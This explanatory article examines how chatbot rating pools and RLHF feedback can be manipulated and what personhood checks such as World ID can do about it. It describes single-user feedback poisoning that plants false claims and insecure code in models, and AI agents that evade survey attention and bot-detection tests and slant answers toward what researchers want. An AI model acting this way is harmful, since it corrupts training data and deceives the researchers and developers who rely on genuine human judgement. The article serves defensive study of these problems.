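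In the experiments, the test caught attackers who promoted a target model and voted at random in all other battles, but it missed those who followed the public ranking in the other battles. Huang and colleagues then had the platform publish a slightly falsified ranking, so that anyone who copied it would be detectable. More falsification made detection easier but made the ranking less useful.

That trap would probably not catch the hired voters whom Huang and colleagues considered almost impossible to stop, because these voters can follow their own taste whenever the target model is absent. The test can also flag honest voters. Someone who mostly asks questions in Hungarian may prefer a model that most users dislike, and with enough votes will look like a manipulator.

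### Discounting accounts that vote alike

A platform can give less weight to accounts that tend to agree, rather than remove suspicious accounts. Idena's rule of one vote per pool was a simple version of this, and it worked because members had openly joined the pools. An operator could get around the rule by withdrawing members before a vote so that they counted separately again. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that this could amount to a takeover.

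A rating platform would have to infer the groups from the votes. A standard formula from survey statistics treats n observations with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If 39 accounts always vote together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. If they agree only loosely, with ρ at 0.2, they count as about 4.5.

The formula heavily discounts large groups of honest people, even when their votes are only slightly correlated. Suppose 700 raters favour answers of type A and 300 favour type B, and the correlation within each camp is only 0.05. The 700 then count as 19.5 and the 300 as 18.8, so a clear majority almost disappears. A platform could avoid this by discounting only very high correlations, but a campaign could then stay below the threshold by telling its members to vote as they like on questions it isn't trying to influence. An attacker could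 also turn the discount against a rival group by recruiting a few people to copy the group's votes so closely that the platform mistakes the group for a campaign.

### Requiring agreement across groups

Ohlhaver and colleagues favour giving more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that X and Meta use to attach fact-checking notes to posts, applies this idea. Users rate notes as helpful or not, and the core of the algorithm explains each rating roughly as

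rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these terms from the ratings alone. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for that support, so the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If both camps like it, viewpoint cannot explain the support, so the estimate rises and the note can appear.

A campaign within a single camp therefore achieves little, however large it is, because it needs people in both camps. Some members could rate like the other side for a few weeks and then vote with the rest of the campaign on the note it is targeting. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) confirms that coordinated groups can fabricate cross-camp agreement against the core algorithm, though the deployed systems have further safeguards. A personhood check would make this harder by preventing one person from keeping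 an account in each camp.

Raters can block a note with less subtle tactics. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm could be completely degraded when 5 to 20 per cent of raters were bad, depending on how polarised the other raters were and how strongly they favoured their own side. Coordinated raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting the rest, so the damage might be difficult to notice. The simulations used artificial raters and the basic algorithm, so the percentages may not hold on X.

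Applying the method to preference data would raise two further difficulties. The algorithm needs each rater to judge many items that others have also judged, but arena visitors cast few votes, mostly on their own prompts. It would also favour answers that nobody objects to. That might suit a question about abortion or immigration, but an answer that only nurses recognise as better would lose to a blander one unless the platform asked nurses separately.

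### Ballots that a voter cannot prove

Someone who buys votes wants to know that the sellers voted as agreed. In a receipt-free voting system, voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to, so a buyer has to trust the sellers.

Vitalik Buterin's 2019 voting design, MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), combines the deposit against key sharing with a way to deny buyers proof of a vote. Suppose Ana has promised a buyer that she will vote for B. She first secretly sends an encrypted message that replaces her voting key. She then sends an encrypted vote for B with the old key, which makes it invalid, and shows it to the buyer. She casts her real vote, for A, with the new key. The buyer can't tell whether the vote for B counted. A coordinator decrypts the messages, tallies the valid votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the tally is correct. The coordinator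 can see how everyone voted, so the scheme fails if the coordinator is the buyer or works with one.

An arena could adopt part of this idea by letting raters silently change their votes later. It would also have to be careful about publishing prompts alongside votes, because Ana could put an agreed phrase in her prompt and the buyer could look it up to see which answer she chose. A rater could prove a thumbs-up in a chatbot even more easily, with a screenshot, but could undo it afterwards.

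Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such measures may push buyers towards paying for people's time instead. A puppeteer who has held the keys from the start doesn't need a receipt, and neither does a manager who watches employees vote in the office. A company could also pay for the result instead of the votes. If it promised every employee a $500 bonus for its model reaching first place, it wouldn't need to know how any of them voted.

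## Whether the judgement is the rater's own

Suppose Ana enrolled once, runs her own account and has no deal with anyone who cares which answer wins. Her ratings still may not reflect what she thinks. She may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, approve an answer she knows is false, or click without reading.

### AI in crowd work and surveys

Crowd workers began using chatbots to do their tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the wording of the summaries that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. Only a few dozen people took part, and they were writing text rather than choosing between answers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many raters use one today.

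Most of the newer evidence comes from online surveys, which recruit strangers for small payments much as labelling platforms do. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on the survey platform Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have done so for reasons other than using AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that 34.3 per cent of another Prolific sample, from 2024, admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

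Westwood's own experiment used no human respondents. He built a program that read each survey page and sent the question to OpenAI's o4-mini model, along with the program's earlier answers and an invented age, income, education and home state. The program then entered the model's answer with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Its instructions ran to about 500 words and did not cover individual questions.

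Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch people who are not reading. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It also declined 97.7 per cent of the tasks that might have given it away because few people can do them, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that the older checks fail because researchers designed them to detect inattention and misunderstanding, not an opponent that adapts.

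The program could also be told to slant its answers. It named China as America's main military rival in 86.3 per cent of trials, but in 11.7 per cent after Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China. He calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and the race was very close.

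### How survey companies and researchers replied

Panel providers, the companies that recruit survey respondents, had an interest in disputing this. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepts that undetected agents could bias results but presents the problem as solvable. The sharpest criticism came in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel with no human involved. The last kind would have to build a credible account history and pass checks on its device and behaviour over many surveys. Westwood never tested whether his program could do this, and he withheld its code. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another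 used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026.

Their criticism is fair if the concern is large numbers of invented respondents. It is much less reassuring about verified raters. Ana already has a genuine identity, device and account history, so an agent she runs from her own account doesn't need to fake them.

Other researchers think human fraud is the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers an analysis, partly by Prolific employees, which concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data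 integrity and was not involved, called the analysis rigorous but considered coordinated human fraud part of a broader challenge.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and first gave it to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans failed. Several tests were useless because many humans failed them. The five best tests used typing patterns, unusual knowledge, responses to two instructions in invisible text, and the score from Google's reCAPTCHA. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

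| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

If all agents and 2.4 per cent of humans fail the tests, a failure rate of 6 per cent implies that about 3.7 per cent of respondents are agents, and a rate of 41 per cent implies that about 40 per cent are. These estimates could be too high, because people at home may look up answers or paste text, which the supervised participants had less chance to do. They could also be too low, because the tests may miss people who write their own answers with some help from AI.

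Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert with full knowledge of the tests to build an agent that could evade them. The agent evaded every test the expert targeted, which did not include reCAPTCHA. Each run cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes, while the survey paid $1 and took a human 8.2 minutes. The agent was therefore unprofitable for surveys, but expert labelling pays far more. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a task that takes a human 8.2 minutes would pay $6.83, so the same agent would make a small profit.

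These tests would probably work less well on comparisons of chatbot answers. The most effective test, typing patterns, flagged 37 of the 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but someone who picks the better of two answers may type nothing. Invisible instructions could still catch an agent that reads the page's code, or a rater who copies the whole page into a chatbot, but they would not catch a rater who sends the chatbot a screenshot.

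No comparable public measurement seems to exist for preference data. The evidence from labelling is mainly cases such as the GPT-generated reasoning in Scale AI's internal documents and the dismissed ChatGPT reviewers. These cases show that some raters use AI, but not how many.

### The thousandth rating

When Ana registers at the arena, her phone sends a proof that covers only her secret and her nullifier. The proof does not cover the two answers she will later see or how she will choose between them, so the arena cannot tell whether she thought about her choice or copied it.

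Asking a rater for a fresh proof with every rating would not show that the judgement is her own, because her phone can produce the proof while a chatbot does the reading. Even a face check at every rating would show only that she is sitting there. To detect the chatbot, the platform would have to watch what she reads and which other programs and devices she uses, and it could still miss a second phone on her lap.

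Paid raters have a strong incentive to let a chatbot choose for them. Suppose a platform pays 75 cents a comparison, and reading both answers carefully takes three minutes. A careful rater earns $15 an hour, while one who submits a chatbot's choice every 30 seconds earns $90. Visitors to an arena are less likely to do this, since most come to see the answers.

Raters who delegate to a chatbot distort the results more than raters who click at random, because their errors favour the same answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a short answer, A, and a popular chatbot always picks the longer answer, B. If 30 per cent of raters follow the chatbot, A gets only 42 per cent of the votes. B wins whenever more than one rater in six delegates. A thousand verified people might supply several hundred copies of one chatbot's choice, so their ratings would not be independent even though nobody had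 organised them.

A model may also infer what the people running the study want. When Westwood asked his program to guess the purpose of a published experiment on support for military strikes, it was right in more than 80 per cent of trials. An AI rater could similarly favour the answer the developer seems to prefer.

Hidden delegation is worse for developers than openly training on AI feedback. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback in place of human data because human data is so hard to collect. A developer who does this openly chooses the model, can study its biases and pays much less. When raters secretly delegate to a chatbot, the developer pays human wages for the chatbot's preferences and records them as what people want.

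Some uses of AI improve a rating. If a nurse asks a chatbot for the source of a drug dosage, checks that source and then prefers the answer with the correct dosage, the judgement is still her own. A platform can allow raters to look up facts with AI and forbid them to ask it which answer is better, but it will rarely be able to tell which they did.

### Lending a proof to an AI agent

World now offers a legitimate way to attach a personhood proof to software, a toolkit called AgentKit that it launched in March 2026 (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World argues that many agents do useful work for people and that websites need a way to admit them without being overrun. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes the company's example of Moltbook, where a few individuals used large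 numbers of agents to promote cryptocurrency tokens and distort engagement metrics.

Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains how the delegation works at Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers for AI agents. The owner passes the Orb check, then adds the address of the agent's wallet to a public register called AgentBook. From then on, the agent signs each request itself with a cryptographic key held in the wallet, and the owner doesn't have to be present. The signed message includes the web address the agent is requesting and expires after a short time, so nobody can reuse it later. The website checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

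The register also lets a website count people instead of agents. Exa's *World AgentKit*, a guide to using the toolkit with Exa's search service, says that the lookup turns the wallet into an anonymous code for its human owner. Each owner gets 100 free requests a month for each of two services, however many agents they run. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a similar test in which agents bought 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified human regardless of how many agents that person had.

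If a rating arrived with such a proof, the platform could infer that a person with an Orb credential had registered the agent, and that whoever held the agent's key had signed the request. It could also recognise other agents with the same owner. It could not infer that the owner had read either answer, agreed with the choice or known about it. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* reports that World's product chief compared the arrangement to a power of attorney. The comparison works for shopping, where an owner can authorise a purchase in advance, but an owner cannot judge answers before seeing them.

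A limit on votes per person would still help, though agents would use far more of it than people do. If the limit were 100, an agent could cast all 100 votes in an afternoon, while Chatbot Arena's users cast 3.5 on average. Each owner of an agent would then have about as much influence as 29 average users.

The proof would be more useful as a label. A platform could store ratings from declared agents separately or refuse them. But Ana could open an account with her ordinary World ID and let an undeclared agent do the rating, so the absence of an AgentKit proof would not show that a human had made the choice.

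### One persistent user

A person can also misreport a judgement without any help from AI, by giving a thumbs-up to a statement they know to be false. Hillel and colleagues simulated such an attack by a single user in *LLM Hypnosis*. The user could write prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers but could not edit the answers or the training data. The prompts led the model to produce the false claim some of the time, and the user approved it whenever it appeared.

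Hillel and colleagues got their main results with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. They mixed the hostile feedback with ordinary records from an existing dataset and trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from approval or disapproval of individual responses.

| Task after training | Hostile records | All records | False or insecure responses |
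|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between a true and a false statement about an invented entity | 200 | 2,000 | 51% or 65%, depending on the type of prompt (5% before) |
| Choose between true and false financial news | 100 | 10,100 | 73% (34% without hostile records) |
| Choose between secure and insecure code | 200 | 2,000 | 53% |
| Write code freely | 200 | 2,000 | 60% |
| Answer an open question about a planted claim | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% |

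The second row shows that the attack worked even when hostile records made up only 1 per cent of the data. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile records, not their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so does little to cancel the false claim. If so, an obscure subject would be easier to attack than a popular one that many honest users give feedback on. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the attack.

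The last row matters most for ordinary chatbot use, because users normally ask open questions. With 1,000 to 5,000 records in total, 10 to 40 per cent of them hostile, the model reverted to its earlier answers when asked open questions about the planted facts. Getting the claim into 16 per cent of open answers took 5,000 hostile records, in an experiment that Hillel and colleagues describe as preliminary. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often.

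The effect was also weaker with direct preference optimisation, where false choices reached 11 per cent and false open answers 5 per cent. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but the figures are several times smaller.

This evidence does not show that one person could change ChatGPT or Claude. Hillel and colleagues found that the prompts led GPT-5 to produce the planted claim 43 per cent of the time, but they did not train that model. A developer may remove near-identical prompts, limit how much any user contributes, or give little weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies rarely disclose such safeguards, and the study could not test them.

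A personhood check would let the attacker in, since the attacker is a unique human with one account. But it could help enforce a limit on how much feedback each person gives. With a limit of 50 records per person, submitting 200 hostile records would take four people. In the experiment, 100 was the smallest number of hostile records that had a statistically significant effect, but the result might differ for a larger or more obscure pool, so a limit of 50 would not guarantee safety.

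### Catching careless raters

Most bad ratings probably come from people who are tired, bored or in a hurry and have nothing to promote. Platforms have dealt with such raters for years, mainly by using test questions and comparing raters with one another.

#### Test questions

A platform can mix in comparisons to which it already knows the right answer. Suppose there are ten, each with two options, and a rater must get at least eight right to pass. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5 per cent of the time, while a careful rater who gets each comparison right 95 per cent of the time passes about 99 per cent of the time.

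This works well for factual tasks but poorly for preferences, which often have no right answer. The platform can find pairs in which one answer is plainly terrible, but a rater who spots those may still be careless about close pairs. If it treats the majority's choice as the right answer, it will expel honest people. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer one answer in each of ten pairs, and an honest rater has the same chance of choosing it each time. That rater would pass the eight-out-of-ten test only about 47 per cent of the time.

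A capable AI passes tests with known answers more reliably than most humans do. If a platform makes its test questions harder, the raters most likely to pass will include those who asked a chatbot.

#### Agreement between raters

Another option is to give several raters the same pair and see whether they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so statisticians often correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

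κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pick the first answer 70 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance in 58 per cent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree in 79 per cent, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Low agreement may mean that raters are careless or that their opinions differ. If opinion on a pair is split 52 to 48, two attentive people will agree only 50.1 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they chose at random. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers so similar that a choice between them would be mostly noise. Two people who send every pair to the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly, so high agreement does not guarantee that the judgements are the raters' own.

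A platform can avoid penalising unusual tastes by comparing each rater's choices with their own earlier ones. For example, it can show a rater the same pair of answers a week later, in reverse order. A rater who clicks at random will pick the same answer only half the time, while one with a firm preference should pick it again. But honest raters also waver on close pairs, and most chatbots would choose fairly consistently, so this check can miss raters who let a chatbot choose for them.

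#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their choices relate to other raters' choices, so it doesn't require known correct answers. The simplest version pays a bonus whenever two raters agree, but everyone can collect the bonus by always picking the first answer.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013. For two raters, Ana and Ben, a simple version of the score is

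score = agreement on the same pair − agreement on two different pairs

Each term is 1 if they pick the same position, first or second, and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the benefit of choosing without reading. Suppose the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, and Ben finds it 80 per cent of the time. If Ana is equally careful and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the same pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. On different pairs they agree half the time, so her average score is 0.18. With a bonus of 50 cents a point, she earns an average of 9 cents per comparison. If careful reading takes time she values at 6 cents, she is 3 cents better off than if she clicked at random.

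| What the raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Ana's average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 9 cents |
| Ana clicks at random, Ben reads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always pick the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ana uses a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, Ben reads | 0.74 | 0.50 | 12 cents |
| Both use the same chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25 cents |

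The second and third rows show that the scheme discourages laziness, but the last two show that it rewards raters for using AI. Two raters who use the same chatbot earn nearly three times as much as two who read, and they save the reading time.

The bonus can penalise honest raters whose taste differs from the majority's, even if nobody uses AI. Suppose 70 per cent of raters like short answers and 30 per cent, including Ana, like long ones. Each pair has one short and one long answer, in random order. If Ana reports her real preference, another rater agrees with her on the same pair 30 per cent of the time, and her average score is 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2. If she pretends to like short answers, it is 0.7 − 0.5, or +0.2. Raters like Ana would learn from the bonus to report the majority's taste, and the developer would not find out that 30 per cent of raters prefer long answers.

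The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, penalises minority opinions less. Raters state their own choice and predict how many others will make each choice. They score higher for choices that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If raters on average expected 20 per cent to prefer long answers and 30 per cent do, choosing the long answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and choosing the short one scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Ana now does better by telling the truth. But she has to answer a second question about every pair, and the theory assumes a large pool of raters who start from similar beliefs about the population. She could also ask a chatbot for both the choice and the prediction.

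## Who is left out and what the check reveals

A rating pool that admits only verified people collects the preferences of those who can pass the check and are willing to take it. If they want different things from a chatbot than everyone else does, their ratings will misrepresent what users prefer, even if the pool contains no fake accounts.

### Who can pass

By April 2026, World's 18 million Orb users had used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each, according to figures from World's product chief in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Even if everyone with an Orb credential used ChatGPT every week, they would make up about 2 per cent of its weekly users.

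Many of them live in a few places where World recruited heavily. Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project* reports World's claim that it enrolled millions of Filipinos within eight months of launching there in February 2025. World also scanned 1.2 million people in Thailand and, prosecutors allege, more than 400,000 in São Paulo, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID’s biometric data collection practices*. If "millions" means at least two million scans, these three places supplied about a fifth of the worldwide total but have about 2.5 per cent of the world's population.

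A passport check would reach far more people, since the International Civil Aviation Organization has put the number of electronic passports in circulation at more than a billion, or about one for every eight people. But people mostly get passports to travel abroad, so the check favours those who can afford to. It also shuts out many refugees and stateless people. The Orb does not require identity documents, but Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* notes that World registers only adults, which excludes many teenagers who use chatbots.

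### What exclusion does to an average

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should answer questions about money with one firm recommendation (A) or a list of options (B). Of its users, 40 per cent have a passport, and 60 per cent of those prefer A. Among the users without a passport, only 35 per cent do. Across all users, A's share is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%

so most people prefer B. An arena that admits only passport holders will find that 60 per cent prefer A. A reward model that should have scored B higher by 0.20 will score A higher by 0.41. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because a million passport holders would give the same wrong answer with greater precision.

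Survey companies correct lopsided samples by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups. Suppose the arena lets people without passports join with a phone number, and 50 of them join 950 passport holders. The raw result is still about 59 per cent for A. To restore the true proportions, the arena multiplies each passport holder's vote by about 0.42 and each of the other votes by 12. On average this gives the correct 45 per cent, but most of the result now depends on 50 people. The margin of error therefore grows from about 3 points to 8, and the arena can no longer be confident that B is ahead.

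The weights also give cheats more influence, because each account that joined with a phone number, the weaker check, now counts as much as 28 passport holders. If ten of the 50 phone accounts belong to someone who always votes for A, A's weighted share rises to about 53 per cent and A wins.

Weighting cannot represent a group if none of its members took part. It also assumes that the members who did take part resemble the rest. If the 50 who joined were split evenly between A and B, the weighted result would be 54 per cent for A, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

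The arena's operators also have to know which group each rater belongs to, but a proof of personhood is meant to reveal as little as possible. Passport apps can disclose a rater's country or age, though each extra fact makes the rater easier to identify. If one in a thousand of the 477,322 users in the Chatbot Arena records came from a particular country, that country would have about 477 users. If their birth years were spread evenly over 60 years, about eight would share each birth year, and about four would share both a birth year and a sex.

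### People who could verify but leave

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues recommend logins tied to an email address, social media profile or phone number. They note that this often adds no burden for honest users, because most people already have one. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A visitor might stop asking about debt, divorce or an illness, and the site would then collect less data on which answers people prefer on those subjects.

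No arena or labelling company seems to have published measurements of how identity checks affect participation. An arena could test this by asking a random half of its new visitors to verify themselves, then recording how many leave and whether those who stay ask different questions from the unverified half. Differences in votes would be harder to interpret, because the unverified half would probably include both more fake accounts and a wider range of people.

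### One pseudonym for every prompt

When Ana joined the arena in the earlier example, it stored her nullifier, 28, and never received her name. Since then it has filed all her prompts and choices under that number. Suppose she asks about a rash in March, pastes in a reference for a colleague at a named school in April, and asks in May how to leave her husband. Someone who read all three prompts might work out who she is without breaking any cryptography.

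In 2006, for example, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

On a site without a personhood check, a user could open a new account to keep new prompts separate from old ones. A strict limit of one account per person removes that option, so a leak or a court order could expose years of the user's prompts at once.

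The arena could reduce the danger by changing the purpose text, and with it Ana's nullifier, every quarter. A leaked file would then link her prompts only within a single quarter. Lowering the cap from 100 votes a year to 25 a quarter would keep her from gaining extra votes. But a cheat whom the arena expelled could return the next quarter. The arena could also store the votes without the prompts, but a developer needs both to train a reward model.

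### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Vitalik Buterin made a broader objection in his 2025 essay *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* He accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve important privacy problems, but argues that strictly limiting each person to one identity is still dangerous because pseudonymity in practice depends on having several accounts. Someone may have one account under their own name and another for opinions that could make them lose a job. If a service allows only one account, people may have to do everything under one public identity.

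He adds that a proof cannot protect people from coercion. A government or an employer could demand the secret used to compute someone's nullifiers. If Ana had to hand over her secret, 5, anyone who had it could calculate that she was number 28 at the arena and number 17 at the chatbot company, and could look up her history at both.

Buterin still wants some limits, since voting and handing out money both require a way to stop one person from posing as thousands. Ideally, he suggests, the cost of having N identities would grow with N². If one cost $1, ten would cost $100 and a hundred would cost $10,000, so a second account would be affordable but a large number would not. He thinks the closest realistic approach is "pluralistic identity", in which several systems overlap and none dominates. Some could rely on people vouching for one another, others on states, companies or biometrics. If one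 system became nearly universal, services could demand it from everyone and the original problem would return.

Adler and colleagues set out the requirements for personhood credentials a year before Buterin's essay, but the several issuers and separate pseudonyms in their design address some of the concerns he raised in it. A service that accepts their credentials could also allow two or three accounts per credential, which would leave room for a private account while limiting the total. Their design is weaker against coercion, because a phone can keep the credential's secret from a website but cannot stop someone from forcing its owner to unlock it.

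Losing a second account matters less at an arena than on a social network, because raters do not build a public profile. Ana mainly needs the arena not to keep a long record of what she asks. Accepting several issuers would make the arena somewhat less accurate, because it would let some people hold extra accounts.

### Paying people to enrol

World ran its trials largely in developing countries before its 2023 launch. In 2022, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi investigated the trials for *MIT Technology Review*, interviewing more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan. They reported that World's representatives used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent.

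Regulators later raised similar objections. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of World's launch there, about a quarter of its users worldwide at the time, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University. Each received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, then roughly $50. In the court case that followed, campaigners accused World of breaking the Data Protection Act and violating the constitutional right to privacy (Kenya Law, 2025). *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the High Court ordered World to delete the data in May 2025, finding that it had obtained consent by offering tokens.

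According to the Katiba Institute, which brought the case, the court also barred World from collecting more data if it has not adequately assessed the risks to people's data or if it induces consent with cryptocurrency. World had argued that its system preserved privacy. By January 2026 Kenya's regulator had confirmed that the company had deleted the data.

The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines reached a similar conclusion and ordered Tools for Humanity to stop operations. Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity* dates the order to 23 September 2025, though the commission announced it in October. The commission's deputy commissioner told Ronda (2025), in *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*, that World had been offering cryptocurrency worth between 2,000 pesos and $100 at 31 locations. BusinessWorld's *Tools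 for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists the legal grounds as invalid consent due to undue influence, lack of transparency, excessive collection of biometric data and a risk of grave and irreparable injury.

Tools for Humanity said that it does not store, sell or buy biometric data and that the order came after a year-long compliance process, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). The company planned to ask the commission to reconsider. As far as public reports show, the order still stands.

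Brazil's national data protection authority ordered World to suspend financial incentives, but a São Paulo city council inquiry found that World kept offering rewards through its app, according to Biometric Update. Consumer prosecutors have since sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business, alleging that World paid people 300 to 700 reais ($59 to $138) for iris scans, mostly in busy, low-income areas. The prosecutors want a permanent ban on paid scans and at least 240 million reais in collective compensation. The allegations remain unproven, and Tools for Humanity had not commented when Biometric Update reported the lawsuit.

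These decisions could also affect paid rating pools. Torpey reports that World now offers to put Orbs in employers' offices so that staff can enrol for its deepfake check on Zoom. A labelling company could do the same, but if it required an iris scan for work, its raters would be giving up biometric data for wages instead of tokens. A regulator that considers $50 in tokens an undue influence might well object to a job offer too, especially in a country with few other jobs.

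### Is a scrambled iris still personal data?

Colombia's regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, ordered World to close there in October 2025. World appealed, arguing that its iris codes were no longer personal data because it had encrypted them and split them across several systems. As ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* explains, the regulator rejected this argument in 2026 because the system could still identify the person behind a code. It also found that people's consent was not as free or informed as Colombia's data protection law requires. World cannot appeal again, and an independent body must certify that it has deleted all the data, including the iris codes.

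The regulator's reasoning probably applies to any biometric check of uniqueness, because such a check has to recognise a returning person no matter how many parties hold pieces of the code.

European regulators have also acted against World. In March 2024, Spain ordered it to stop collecting iris scans and to block the data it already had, according to El HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026). Bavaria's data protection authority, which led the European case because World had its European headquarters in Germany, later found that World had breached the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. World planned to return to Spain in 2026 but postponed this after the Spanish regulator warned it in February. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning in May 2024 because the commissioner considered collecting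 face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. Torpey also mentions action by authorities in Portugal and Indonesia.

Deletion orders protect people's privacy but can undermine the limit of one account per person. Thai authorities told World's local representative in November 2025 to delete the biometric data of 1.2 million people. If World deletes a person's code but leaves their World ID active, the Orb will no longer recognise them, and they could enrol again in another country and vote twice. If World cancels the World ID as well, honest raters lose their accounts.

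### A gated pool or a chosen panel

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing its raters. It might build a vetted panel, selecting applicants until the group has the right mix of ages, countries or professions. It could also draw a random sample, for example by picking home addresses at random and inviting someone from each.

| | Gated open pool | Vetted panel | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
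| Coverage | People with an accepted credential who choose to visit | A planned mix, drawn from people who applied | Potentially everyone in the sampled area, except those who decline |
| What the operator knows | A lasting code, prompts and choices | Names, payment details and ratings | Addresses, backgrounds and ratings |
| A likely fraud | Buying or renting verified accounts | Faking qualifications or letting someone else do the work | Letting a chatbot answer |

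Vetted panels can be diverse. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds along with their ratings of 21 language models. The dataset included samples designed to reflect the populations of Britain and the United States. But it contains only about 8,000 conversations, while Arena has millions of votes on whatever its visitors wanted to ask. Huang and colleagues describe this as a basic tension, because a developer has more control with a known group but may learn less about real use. They cite a study in which Mechanical Turk workers rated generated text very differently than school teachers did. Checking that every worker was a unique human would not have removed that difference.

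Random sampling offers better protection against fraud because an attacker cannot volunteer. In 2020, before chatbots could fill in a survey, the Pew Research Center found that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in opt-in online polls gave bogus answers, compared with about 1 per cent in panels recruited by address. Random samples also have gaps, because most people ignore the invitation, and a worldwide sample would be extremely expensive.

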